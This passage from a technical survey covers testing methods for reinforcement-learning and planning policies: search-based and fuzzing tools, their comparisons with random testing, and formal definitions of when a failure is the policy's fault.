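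In experiments on humanoid control and simulated driving, Uesato and colleagues found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than with standard sampling, in minutes to hours instead of days. The speedup depends on how closely the tested agent's failures resemble those of the weaker agents. If the tested agent has a weakness that they lack, the search will seldom try the situations that expose it.

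### Dangerous states near a successful run

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) first search for a sequence of actions that completes the task. They use a depth-first search, without the tested policy. When the search reaches an unsafe state, it backs up and tries a different action. The successful sequence becomes a reference run, and the points where the search had to back up show where the dangerous situations are.

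Tappler and colleagues call a state on the reference run a boundary state if success is still possible from it but one wrong action can lead to a state from which every policy fails. They replay the reference actions up to a boundary state and then let the tested policy take over. The test fails if the policy reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps.

In the car and wall example, a search that always tries holding speed before braking finds the following reference run from a gap of 12 at speed 4. The tested policy is again the one that holds its speed until the gap is 5 or less.

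| Gap | Speed | Reference action | Boundary state? | Tested policy from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | hold | no | crashes |
| 8 | 4 | brake | yes | crashes |
| 5 | 3 | brake | yes | stops in time |
| 3 | 2 | brake | yes | stops in time |
| 2 | 1 | hold | no | stops in time |
| 1 | 1 | brake | yes | stops in time |

The reference run can also show that a failure was avoidable. When the tested policy crashes from a gap of 8 at speed 4, the tester already has a sequence of actions that stops the car safely from the same state. The reference run doesn't have to be optimal for this, and no further analysis is needed. Tappler and colleagues leave out states from which every policy fails, because testing the agent there wouldn't show anything about what it has learned.

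This argument is weaker if the environment is partly random. The reference run shows that success is possible, but it may have depended on luck. The search must also try each action several times to see its different outcomes. For at least a 90% chance of seeing an outcome that has a probability of 10%, it needs 22 attempts, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1.

The choice of test states also affects whether the agent can still succeed. One test suite adds states slightly before or after each boundary state on the reference run, so the rest of that run still shows a way to succeed. Another suite starts a few steps before the boundary state and tries every combination of actions from there, which can take the agent off the reference run and into a state it can't recover from. Tappler and colleagues discard tests that consistently end before the agent takes over, but this doesn't exclude states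 where failure is certain and hasn't happened yet.

They tested agents trained to play the video game *Super Mario Bros.* An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10% of the tests at boundary states, while an agent with a larger set of moves failed about 38%. Training took several days on a computing cluster, but the search took only a few minutes on a laptop, partly because running and jumping to the right is enough to finish most levels. In a task where success is hard to find, the search for a reference run could be the slowest part of the test.

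### Random walks in planning tasks

In AI planning, the tester usually has a written model of the task. The model represents a state as a list of variable values and lists each action's conditions and effects. The tester can use it to compute what any action would do and estimate how far a state is from the goal. Steinmetz and colleagues use such a model to generate test states for neural network policies.

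The fuzzer starts with a pool containing only the initial state. It repeatedly picks a state from the pool, takes a random walk of up to five actions and adds the state where the walk ends. It skips actions that lead to states it can easily show to be unsolvable. In the biased version, it runs the tested policy from each possible next state and favours states from which the policy needs more steps to reach the goal. If the policy doesn't reach the goal from a state, that state is a candidate for the pool, but the walk doesn't continue through it, which stops the fuzzer from collecting a cluster of neighbouring failures.

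The bias often made a large difference. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the share of test states that were solvable but that the policy failed to solve rose from 8.5% to 64.4%. In a transport task, it rose from 17.7% to 50.9%. In a harder variant of Blocksworld, however, it fell from 5.9% to 1.1%.

Steinmetz and colleagues also tested a novelty filter, which adds a state to the pool only if it contains a pair of variable values that no earlier state there had. The filter had little effect on the share of bug states but usually spread them over more separate regions of the task.

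A long run may only mean that the goal is far away. Schuler, Eisenhut and colleagues (2023) explain in *Action Policy Testing with Heuristic-Based Bias Functions* that the fuzzer should prefer states from which the policy takes a long route although a short one exists. Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into three measures in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*. Each measure compares the cost of part of the policy's run, from state *s*ᵢ to a later state *s*ⱼ, with an estimated distance *h*, and takes the largest difference over all such pairs of states.

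The table shows them applied to an invented case. The policy takes 10 steps to get from *s*ᵢ to *s*ⱼ, although the direct route takes 4 and the way back takes 1. Over those 10 steps, the distance to the goal falls from 12 to 9.

| Bias | Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Loopiness: has the policy nearly gone in a circle? | cost − *h*(*s*ⱼ, *s*ᵢ) | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Detour: was there a shorter route? | cost − *h*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) | 10 − 4 = 6 |
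| Surface: has the policy come closer to the goal? | cost − (*h*(*s*ᵢ) − *h*(*s*ⱼ)) | 10 − 3 = 7 |

If the distances are exact and the state is solvable, a positive detour or surface value proves that the policy's run is not optimal. Exact distances usually take too long to compute, so Eisenhut and colleagues mostly used a fast estimate that ignores how one action can undo the effects of another.

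Eisenhut and colleagues compared the new biases with unbiased walks and with a bias towards costly policy runs. At least one new bias beat both in 12 of 18 combinations of policy type and task. In a task based on unloading aircraft parts, the share of confirmed bug states was 51.8% with the detour bias, 41.7% with the cost bias and 35.9% with no bias. But the gains over the cost bias were often small, and unbiased walks did best in two of the tasks. Even exact distances didn't help consistently. They doubt that further biases will bring much improvement.

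### Choosing the worst outcomes

The planning tasks above are deterministic. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks in which an action can have several outcomes. The policy chooses every action, and the fuzzer then chooses which outcome follows.

For each possible next state, the fuzzer estimates the distance to an unsafe state. In one task, a truck moves along a line and must not drive past either end. Suppose the line ends at cell 20, and the policy brakes when the truck is at cell 14, moving 3 cells per step. If braking works, the truck moves 2 cells and has 4 left. If it fails, the truck moves 3 cells and has 3 left, so the fuzzer chooses the failure.

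If several states are equally close to danger, the fuzzer can look further ahead until one appears closer than the others or it finds an unsafe state. It then either moves to the closest state, which Jain and colleagues call the greedy strategy, or picks a state at random, weighting each by *e*⁻ʰ, where *h* is its estimated distance from danger. If two states have distances of 1 and 3, the fuzzer has an 88% chance of picking the closer one.

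A fuzzer that makes the brakes fail at every step can send even a careful policy off the end of the line. Because the model lists outcomes without probabilities, the fuzzer also can't prioritize likely accidents, as adaptive stress testing does. Jain and colleagues therefore use the fuzzer only to produce candidates, and run a separate search to check whether a safe policy existed.

They compared five settings: uniform random choice of outcomes, and the greedy and weighted strategies with a lookahead of either one step or unlimited depth. Each setting ran 1,000 times on every test problem. The results fell into three groups:

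- In four control problems, including Cart-Pole, every action has only one outcome, so all five settings behaved identically.
- In both versions of Blocksworld, no setting found an unsafe run.
- In the remaining tasks, the distance estimate clearly helped. Unlimited lookahead had the greatest advantage in finding unsafe runs, but it also took by far the most time. The choice between greedy and weighted selection mattered mainly with one-step lookahead.

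The Blocksworld result doesn't prove that those policies are safe. If 1,000 uniformly random runs contain no failure, the failure rate under uniform sampling is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The guided settings give no such bound because they choose outcomes deliberately. They can also miss an unsafe run because the fuzzer never goes back to try the outcomes it passed over.

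## Does guidance find more failures than random testing?

Guided search takes more computation than random testing, which runs the policy from random starting states, so it is worth using only if it finds more failures. The first evaluations of MDPFuzz and CureFuzz did not include random testing as a baseline, but later studies did. The results depend on the task, on whether the budget is set in tests or hours, and on what counts as a separate failure.

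### MDPFuzz without its density estimate

Mazouni and Gotlieb first ran the original MDPFuzz code and then rewrote the tool from the published algorithm. They found two bugs in the code for Coop Navi, a game with three agents. First, the pool stored a reference to the live simulator state instead of a copy of each starting state. By the end of a run it contained the final state, and mutating a finished game produced very short runs. Second, the code computed a perturbed copy of each start but never ran it, so fixing only the first bug would have given every start a sensitivity of zero. In BipedalWalker, the check that a mutated start differs from its parent was disabled, and about 20% of mutations changed nothing.

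Mazouni and Gotlieb compared MDPFuzz with a simpler version that adds a mutated start to the pool only if the reward falls, so it needs no density estimate. With the bugs fixed, the simpler version found more failures on three of the four original tasks, and MDPFuzz found more on the fourth, CARLA. When they left the Coop Navi bugs in, MDPFuzz found more failures there too, as in the original paper, which suggests that the bugs already existed during the first evaluation. The original code included the simpler version only for BipedalWalker, and that code computed the density without using it. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that Pang and colleagues ran their published comparison this way, which would have made the simpler version look slower than it is.

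Mazouni and Gotlieb used the rewritten tool to make a cleaner comparison on seven tasks, adding Cart-Pole, the spacecraft landing task Lunar Lander, and Taxi, in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger on a grid. MDPFuzz, the simpler version and random testing each ran 5,000 tests, five times per task (three in CARLA). Because the number of tests was fixed, the slow density estimate did not reduce how many MDPFuzz ran. The simpler version still found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on every task, with 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA. The density estimate also more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulation is slow.

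Results were similar across three novelty thresholds and across 20 combinations of the other two settings. Most of the estimated densities were either close to zero or extremely large, so moving the threshold reclassified few runs.

Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks, so favouring starts with low reward and high sensitivity does seem to help. The exception was Lunar Lander, where the tested policy failed in only about 0.5% of runs and all three methods found about the same number of failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the policy from four million evenly spaced starts and found that failures were denser in some regions than in others, which a fuzzer should have been able to exploit.

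Mazouni and colleagues also found that MDPFuzz tied with random testing on Lunar Lander, and suspected poor settings for the density estimate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version without a density estimate tied as well. MAP-Elites, the quality-diversity search from the previous section, is guided differently and found up to 206% more failures than random testing with the same number of tests (5,000). This may be because MAP-Elites keeps low-reward starts for many different kinds of landing, while MDPFuzz picks starts by sensitivity.

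Small design choices can reverse whether guidance finds more failures than random testing. In Taxi, MDPFuzz found 27% fewer failures than random testing in Mazouni and colleagues' experiment, but more in the replication. The experiment mutated a starting state by raising or lowering one value by one, while the replication changed the taxi's position, the passenger's position or the destination. On BipedalWalker, Novelty Search found 90% more failures than random testing with one pair of behaviour measurements and about 20% fewer with another.

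### How many random tests a rare failure needs

If a policy fails in a fraction *p* of random runs, a tester needs 1/*p* tests on average to see the first failure, and *n* tests produce *np* failures on average. On Lunar Lander, where *p* = 0.005, a tester needs about 200 tests per failure and finds about 25 failures in 5,000 tests. The standard deviation of that count is about √25 = 5, so a fuzzer that finds 20% more failures on average could easily appear to tie with random testing.

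A series of tests without any failure also carries information. The probability that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing *n* passes in a row. If the failure rate is *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The last column below assumes 18.2 seconds per test, the average for random testing in Kang and colleagues' CARLA experiments.

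| Failure rate | Tests per failure | Tests for a 95% chance of a failure | Time in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 15 | 45 | 14 minutes |
| 0.5% | 200 | 600 | 3 hours |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 days |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 300,000 | 63 days |

Random testing easily found valid crashes in CARLA, at the rate in the first row. Guidance can help most at the rates in the lower rows, but the published comparisons mostly test policies that fail far more often.

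Lin, Meng and Zheng, in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that reward guidance stops working for such well-trained policies. If a policy earns high reward almost everywhere, the reward gives little information about where to search. Their method, Prior Random Testing, prioritizes starting states that should be difficult given what people know about the task. It reduced testing effort by more than half compared with random testing. If effort means the number of tests before the first failure, halving it is equivalent to doubling *p*, which would reduce the 63 days in the table to about 32.

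MAP-Elites succeeded on Lunar Lander, so reward can still help at a failure rate of 0.5%, at least when combined with a measure of behaviour. Prioritising difficult starts also has a drawback, because the most difficult ones are the most likely to be unsurvivable. In the car and wall example, it would lead to more tests with high speeds and short gaps.

### Six methods with twelve hours each

Kang and colleagues also counted the crashes each method found in the 12-hour sessions they used to time the fuzzers. They tested six methods, repeated every session with five random seeds, and counted a crash only if a second policy succeeded from the same start. Each cell below gives the average number of unique crashes, the average number of tests, and the percentage of tests that produced such a crash.

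| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 of 626,885 (0.91%) | 8,026 of 444,764 (1.81%) | 157 of 2,377 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz (updated version) | 5,861 of 446,376 (1.31%) | 11,945 of 359,301 (3.32%) | 291 of 1,909 (15.19%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 of 86,480 (1.21%) | 1,000 of 87,379 (1.14%) | 140 of 2,217 (6.33%) |
| Diffusion-based generator | 1,210 of 247,001 (0.49%) | 1,050 of 100,906 (1.04%) | 188 of 2,380 (7.92%) |
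| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 of 86,868 (1.21%) | 97 of 7,413 (1.32%) | 77 of 2,067 (3.81%) |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 of 453,012 (1.20%) | 7,330 of 131,919 (5.56%) | 195 of 2,175 (9.02%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, and random testing came second on MountainCar and BipedalWalker. Ranked by crashes per test, however, quality-diversity search came first on BipedalWalker, with 5.56% compared with 3.32% for MDPFuzz, and random testing fell to fifth on MountainCar.

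Over a fixed number of hours, a guided method finds more failures than random testing only if it increases the chance of a failure per test by a larger factor than it increases the time per test. On BipedalWalker, a test from quality-diversity search was 3.1 times as likely to find a crash as a random test but took 3.4 times as long, so the search found 9% fewer crashes than random testing in the same time. A test from MDPFuzz was 1.8 times as likely to find a crash but took only 1.2 times as long, so MDPFuzz found 49% more crashes than random testing.

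Which method finds more crashes per hour on BipedalWalker thus depends partly on the simulator's speed. A random test there takes about 0.1 seconds. Quality-diversity search adds about 0.23 seconds and MDPFuzz about 0.02. If the simulation took longer than about 0.28 seconds and the crash rates stayed the same, quality-diversity search would find more crashes per hour than MDPFuzz. In CARLA, where one test takes around 20 seconds, the extra analysis matters so little that both rankings give the same order.

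Which method finds more crashes can depend on the length of the session too. Kang and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of crashes found over time, which is larger if a method finds its crashes early. On BipedalWalker, quality-diversity search had a 12% larger area than random testing, even though it finished with fewer crashes. It must therefore have been ahead for part of the session, and a tester who stopped then would have ranked it higher.

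CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz stopped before their 12 hours were up on the two simpler tasks. Both discard starts aggressively, and they ran out of new ones within four hours on MountainCar and eight hours on BipedalWalker. CureFuzz averaged 1,000 crashes on BipedalWalker with a spread of 0.0% across the five sessions, which looks more like a built-in limit than a measure of how many crashes it could find. The earlier comparison of time per test assumed full sessions, so its averages for these two tools were too high. SeqDivFuzz needed at most 3.9 seconds per BipedalWalker test, not 5.8, but that is still about 40 times as long as a random test.

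These results contradict the first evaluation of CureFuzz, in which He and colleagues reported that it found substantially more crashes in total than earlier methods. On BipedalWalker, Kang and colleagues found twelve times as many crashes with MDPFuzz as with CureFuzz. Differences in the code may partly explain the disagreement. According to the *ICSE-2024 Replication Package for CUREFUZZ* on GitHub, He and colleagues built their code on the original MDPFuzz repository, where Mazouni and Gotlieb found the bugs. Kang and colleagues used a different version of MDPFuzz. Nobody has shown that the bugs affected He and colleagues' comparison.

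### How certain is the win in CARLA?

CARLA is the most realistic of the three tasks, and its results varied most between sessions. MDPFuzz averaged 291 crashes there, with a standard deviation of about 160 crashes, or 55% of the average. With only five sessions, the 95% confidence interval for its true average is about 90 to 490, which includes random testing's average of 157. The standard deviation was 68% of the average for quality-diversity search and 67% for SeqDivFuzz, but only 4.5% for random testing.

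Kang and colleagues' significance tests rank MDPFuzz alone in first place, but there is one result per measure instead of one per task. Five sessions were too few to produce a significant result for CARLA on its own, because even five wins out of five give a two-sided *p*-value of 0.0625 in the Wilcoxon signed-rank test they used, above their limit of 0.05. MDPFuzz also beat random testing in CARLA in the replication, which provides some independent support, though from only three sessions.

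Even the BipedalWalker totals depend on the setup, although most varied little between the five sessions. In a later experiment, Kang and colleagues reported another set of 12-hour totals for the BipedalWalker policy before retraining it: 8,952 crashes for MDPFuzz, 4,399 for random testing and 2,418 for quality-diversity search. The methods ranked in the same order, but MDPFuzz's lead over random testing was 103%, up from 49%.

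### Did the winning fuzzer use its density estimate?

MDPFuzz's success would support coverage guidance only if the tested version estimated how new each run was. Kang and colleagues don't make clear whether it did. They describe MDPFuzz as measuring coverage with Gaussian mixtures, but say they used an updated version because the replication found that simpler methods often do better. PyPI's *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, the download page for Mazouni and Gotlieb's rewritten tool, lists functions for fuzzing both with and without the density estimate, so the "updated" version could have used either.

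The running times are a better clue, and they suggest that the density estimate was switched off in Kang and colleagues' experiments. In the replication, the estimate more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a test with MDPFuzz took only 24% longer than a random test on BipedalWalker and 40% longer on MountainCar. Even without the density estimate, MDPFuzz needs some additional time because it runs a perturbed copy of each start it keeps to measure that start's sensitivity.

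If so, MDPFuzz won by mutating sensitive starting states and keeping the mutated states that lowered the reward, which agrees with the replication. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz, which both rely on a novelty measure, found fewer crashes than random testing on all three tasks. They found more crashes per test than random testing only on MountainCar.

### What counts as a different crash?

Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as different if either the starting state or the trajectory differs. Almost any change to the start alters the trajectory slightly, so nearly every crash counts as unique. In MountainCar, where only the starting position varies, the 5,861 unique crashes found by MDPFuzz all start from points on a single line, and many of these points may be next to each other. Kang and colleagues reply that two similar crashes can have different causes, such as a misjudgement in one and a slow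 response in the other. This is possible, but the count doesn't distinguish such pairs from near duplicates.

To estimate how many kinds of crash each method found, Kang and colleagues used a procedure from *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025). It compresses the data on each crash into a few dimensions and then groups similar crashes. It increases the number of groups only if this raises a score, which measures how well separated the groups are, by at least 20%. Kang and colleagues applied the procedure once to the starting states and once to the trajectories.

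| Method | BipedalWalker: groups of starts | BipedalWalker: groups of trajectories | CARLA: groups of starts | CARLA: groups of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| Diffusion-based generator | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

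On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes began on varied terrain but unfolded in similar ways. The paper describes their behaviour as the most varied, citing a score of 8, but its table gives that score for the starting states. The trajectories fell into only 2.0 groups, the joint lowest result. The paper also describes MDPFuzz's crashes as mostly similar. This is true in CARLA, where its 291 crashes fell into 2.0 groups while the 157 from random testing fell into 6.2, but not on BipedalWalker, where MDPFuzz's 13.0 groups came close to random testing's 15.8.

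Low scores are hard to interpret. Across all three tasks, 20 of the 36 averages are exactly 2.0 and none is lower. The separation score requires at least two groups, so 2.0 is probably the minimum, and crashes that are all of one kind could also produce it. Kang and colleagues checked the grouping by examining four BipedalWalker crashes. The two from one group were forward falls and the two from another were backward falls. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

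They also report that the methods rarely made the policy crash from the same starting states, and they recommend combining several methods. If they counted only exact matches, the low overlap is weak evidence that the methods complement each other, because two sessions of random testing would also hardly ever share a starting state when there are 63 numbers to vary in CARLA.

One method can find more failures than another but fewer kinds of failure. Bartlett and colleagues compared INDAGO, which searches for starting conditions that a learned model predicts will lead to failure, with their own version, which also favours starting conditions unlike those already selected. In a parking task, INDAGO found a median of 14.5 failures in 5 groups over 50 sessions, while their version found 10 failures in 7 groups.

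### When the two methods use different collision detectors

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, show how an unequal oracle can give one testing method an advantage over another. They repeated a 2023 experiment in which Haq and colleagues had reported that a tester called MORLOT beat random testing. At each step of a simulated drive, MORLOT chooses one of 17 actions, such as slightly steering the vehicle ahead, moving a pedestrian or changing the fog. It uses reinforcement learning to find actions that make the simulated car break one of six requirements, including staying in its lane and avoiding collisions.

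Giamattei and colleagues found a setting in the code that controlled how the program detected violations. By default, random testing used the measured distance between objects, which often stayed just above zero when two of them touched. It therefore missed many collisions that MORLOT's runs detected through the simulator's sensors. Giamattei and colleagues ran random testing with both detection methods, with 20 four-hour sessions on each of three routes. The table gives the average number of violations per session.

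| Route | MORLOT | Random testing with sensors | Random testing with distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the same detector, MORLOT and random testing were statistically indistinguishable. One reason is that MORLOT stores what it learns in a table with one row per state, and describes each state with 19 variables, many of them continuous. It almost never met exactly the same state twice, so it could reuse little of what it had learned.

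Giamattei and colleagues then built a tester that uses a neural network instead of the table and has one goal, to cause a collision with the vehicle ahead. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left-turn route. Its reward grew as the two vehicles got closer, and on the left turn it learned to bring them close without a collision.

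In most of the collisions examined, the vehicle ahead had stopped with part of its body in the tested car's lane, often after hitting an obstacle. Such a collision is evidence of a fault in the tested car's driving only if the car still had room to stop or steer around the vehicle.

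## When is a failure the policy's fault?

A failure is the policy's fault only if another policy could have avoided it. This rules out many of the failures that testers find. Eniser and colleagues used search to check the states from which a Lunar Lander policy failed, and found that at least half of the failures were unavoidable. Steinmetz and colleagues defined this condition formally, and later work in AI planning builds on their definition.

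### The gap between the tested policy and the best one

The tester first chooses a testing objective, a rule that gives a number for how well a policy does from a given state. V^π(*s*) is the value of the tested policy π from state *s*, and V∗(*s*) is the best value that any policy can achieve from there. The state *s* is a bug state if the two differ:

|V^π(*s*) − V∗(*s*)| > 0

For example, to test for collisions, the tester can score a run 1 if it avoids a collision and 0 if it does not. A bug state is then one where V^π(*s*) = 0 and V∗(*s*) = 1.

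The testing objective can differ from the training objective. A driving policy usually learns both to avoid collisions and to arrive quickly. A tester may check only for collisions, because avoiding them is essential and nobody expects a learned policy to find the fastest possible route.

The definition concerns everything the policy does from *s* onwards, so *s* can be a bug state even if the policy's action there is optimal. Flagging only states where the action itself is wrong can miss real bugs. For example, an agent might be in one of two connected rooms, each with its own exit, and only have to get out eventually. A policy that always walks into the other room never leaves, yet no single step is wrong because the other room has an exit too.

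### Confirming a bug with bounds

The tester can measure V^π(*s*) by running the policy, but V∗(*s*) is much harder to find. Suppose the policy reaches the goal at a cost of 20. To show that the state is not a bug, the tester must prove that no plan costs less than 20, which is the problem an optimal planner solves. People often train policies because their task is too large for such a planner.

Bounds on V∗(*s*) can sometimes show whether a failure is the policy's fault, even when the exact value is unknown. A pessimistic bound *H* is a value that the best policy is certain to match or beat. Any complete plan provides one, since the best policy can't do worse than that plan. An optimistic bound *h* is a value that the best policy can't beat, and planners often compute one by solving a simplified version of the task. The table shows what the two bounds can establish when lower costs are better.

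| Policy's cost | Pessimistic bound *H* | Optimistic bound *h* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 12 | Bug: the policy wastes at least 3 |
| 20 | 23 | 12 | Undecided |
| 20 | 23 | 20 | Not a bug: no plan can cost less than 20 |

Steinmetz and colleagues proved that bounds can confirm a bug only in the first row's case, where the tester has found something better than the policy's own run. An optimistic bound can only rule a bug out. If the objective is only to reach the goal, computing such a bound amounts to detecting dead ends, states from which no policy can reach the goal.

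Steinmetz and colleagues also examined whether comparing two states helps. Suppose the policy reaches the goal at a cost of 10 from one state and 20 from a neighbouring one, and the bounds show that the optimal costs differ by at most 5. The policy must then be suboptimal at the second state, but the pessimistic bound there already shows this. The optimistic bound at the first state is at most 10, since the policy reaches the goal for that cost. The bounds can therefore guarantee a difference of at most 5 only if the pessimistic bound at the second state is at most 15, which is below the policy's 20. They proved that, in general, comparing states with these bounds reveals no failure that the bound at a single state would miss. The tester therefore still needs a better plan, and the next section describes how search can find one.

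### Safe states and faulty decisions

Jain and colleagues apply the definition to safety in tasks where an action can have several outcomes. They reverse the numbers, so that V^π(*s*) is 1 if any possible run of the policy from *s* fails, and 0 if none does. While a run is still going, the best achievable value is

V∗(*s*) = min over actions *a* of max over outcomes *s*′ of V∗(*s*′).

The agent picks the action, and the formula then assumes the worst outcome. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, compare this to a game in which an opponent chooses the outcomes. The formula leads to three definitions:

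- A state is safe if V∗(*s*) = 0, meaning that some policy avoids failure whatever the outcomes.
- A safe state is a bug state if the tested policy can fail from it.
- An action is a faulty decision if the policy takes it in a safe state and at least one possible outcome is an unsafe state.

A state can be unsafe without being a failure yet. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues) gives the example of a car that has not crashed but is going too fast to brake in time.

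In the car and wall example, the tested policy holds its speed until the gap is 5 or less. One run starts with a gap of 12 and a speed of 4, written (12, 4). V^π is 1 throughout this run, while V∗ is 0 at (12, 4) and (8, 4) and rises to 1 at (4, 4). Holding speed at (8, 4) is the faulty decision because it causes that rise. The run from (6, 4) contains no faulty decision because V∗ is already 1 at the start.

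Every safe state before the faulty decision on a failing run is also a bug state. V∗ is 0 because the state is safe, but V^π is 1 because the policy can repeat the rest of the run from there and fail. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a policy accelerates towards a wall, and the state in which the car turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug state. There can therefore be many more bug states than mistakes.

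Finding the faulty decision also shows what to repair. If the car brakes at (8, 4) instead of holding, it reaches a gap of 5 at speed 3, where the tested policy starts braking and stops in time. Changing only the first decision, at (12, 4), doesn't help, because the car then reaches a gap of 9 at speed 3, holds its speed twice and hits the wall. Jain and colleagues measure how serious a bug is by the number of decisions that a safe policy would have to change.

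If the same action can have different outcomes, a run can contain several faulty decisions. The agent may take an unnecessary risk, get lucky and return to a safe state, and then take another risk. In their experiments, Jain and colleagues found faulty decisions in 86% of failing runs, almost always just one per run.

### Worst case or probability?

So far, every action in the car example has had one certain outcome. Suppose instead that each time the car brakes, there is a 1% chance that the brakes fail and the car holds its speed for that step. In the worst case they fail every time, so no state with a moving car is safe. There are then no bug states or faulty decisions, even though the policy always crashes from (12, 4). Cascioli and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which an agent that accepts no risk can never cross a road because a meteorite might strike.

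Eniser and colleagues instead call a state a bug if the tested policy is more likely to fail from it than the best possible policy would be. In the car example, the best policy is to brake at every step.

| State | Lowest achievable crash probability | Tested policy's crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 4) | 0.04% | 100% |
| (8, 4) | 3.0% | 100% |
| (4, 4) | 100% | 100% |

The first hold did no harm when the brakes were perfect, but now it raises the lowest achievable crash probability about 75-fold, because the car has less room to recover if the brakes fail. Whether it counts as a faulty decision depends on how much risk the tester accepts. Cascioli and colleagues suggest setting a limit on the failure probability and calling a decision faulty if, after it, the agent can no longer stay within that limit. With a limit of 1%, the first hold is the faulty decision, and with a limit of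 5%, the second hold is. The researchers leave methods for finding such decisions to future work.

Medicine also needs a graded rule, since few treatments are free of risk. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) studies intensive care patients with sepsis. It defines a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Under its rule, the probability that a policy avoids a treatment should be proportional to the treatment's chance of leading to a dead-end.

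Estimating failure probabilities takes many runs from each state, so Eniser and colleagues also use a faster test. They fix the simulator's random seed and check whether another policy would have succeeded with the same seed. If so, they call the failure a seed-bug. The test cases of Betten and colleagues fix all random events with a key, so they allow the same comparison.

A seed-bug may be due only to bad luck. Suppose a driver must choose between two roads without knowing whether either is blocked. The left road is blocked 10% of the time and the right road 20%, so the best policy is to go left. If the left road is blocked and the right road is clear, the driver fails where a policy that went right would have succeeded. This failure counts as a seed-bug even though the driver made the best choice.

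Testing with a single seed can also miss bugs. Eniser and colleagues could compute exactly which test states were bugs in Highway, a game in which a car must get through traffic on a two-lane road. On average, about 589 test states were bugs, but only about 80 runs from the same set of test states were seed-bugs. Most of the difference came from states where the policy happened to succeed with the one seed they tried. Blaming the policy for bad luck seems to be less common. In Lunar Lander, 98% of the seed-bugs their method reported were also bugs.

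### What could the policy have known?

The definitions above compare the tested policy with one that sees the full state, but many agents see only part of it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching it earns 1 and failing earns −1. A policy that saw the goal would score 1 in both mazes, but a policy limited to the agent's observations can't always succeed in both. If it picks a side at random, it averages 0.

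Any policy limited to these observations has a bug state in at least one of the mazes when judged against a policy that sees everything. Beukman and colleagues call the shortfall from the best policy "regret", and the part that no observation-limited policy can avoid "irreducible regret".

Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, give an exact formula for this part when there are two possible actions. Let δ be the cost of the first action minus the cost of the second in a given hidden state. The irreducible regret is

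*D* = ½ (E|δ| − |E δ|),

where E is the average over the hidden states that fit what the agent has observed, weighted by their probabilities. In the maze example, we can treat a reward of 1 as a cost of −1. Going left then costs 2 less than going right in one maze and 2 more in the other. If both mazes are equally likely, E|δ| is 2 and E δ is 0, so *D* = 1.

If the goal is on the left 90% of the time, E δ is −1.6 and *D* falls to 0.2. A policy that always goes left loses 0.2 on average compared with one that sees the goal, and none of this loss is its fault. A policy that always goes right loses 1.8, of which 1.6 is its fault. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a similar split for any mix of training environments.

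Hidden information doesn't always excuse a failure. *D* is zero whenever one action is best in every state that fits the observations. If the car in the wall example couldn't see the wall, braking would still be at least as good as holding in every state, as long as only crashes count, so poor visibility would not excuse the crash from (12, 4). The best policy in the comparison can also remember everything it has observed. If the agent had passed a sign pointing to the goal and forgotten it, the failure would be its fault.

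Because *D* depends on how likely each hidden state is, a verdict based on a single test can be misleading. In the 90% case, a fuzzer could find the maze with the goal on the right and report a bug in the policy that always goes left, even though no policy with the same observations does better on average. The fuzzer might also keep returning to such cases. Beukman and colleagues show that a method that trains on the highest-regret environments can end up using only the two T-shaped mazes and neglect ordinary mazes where the agent could still improve.

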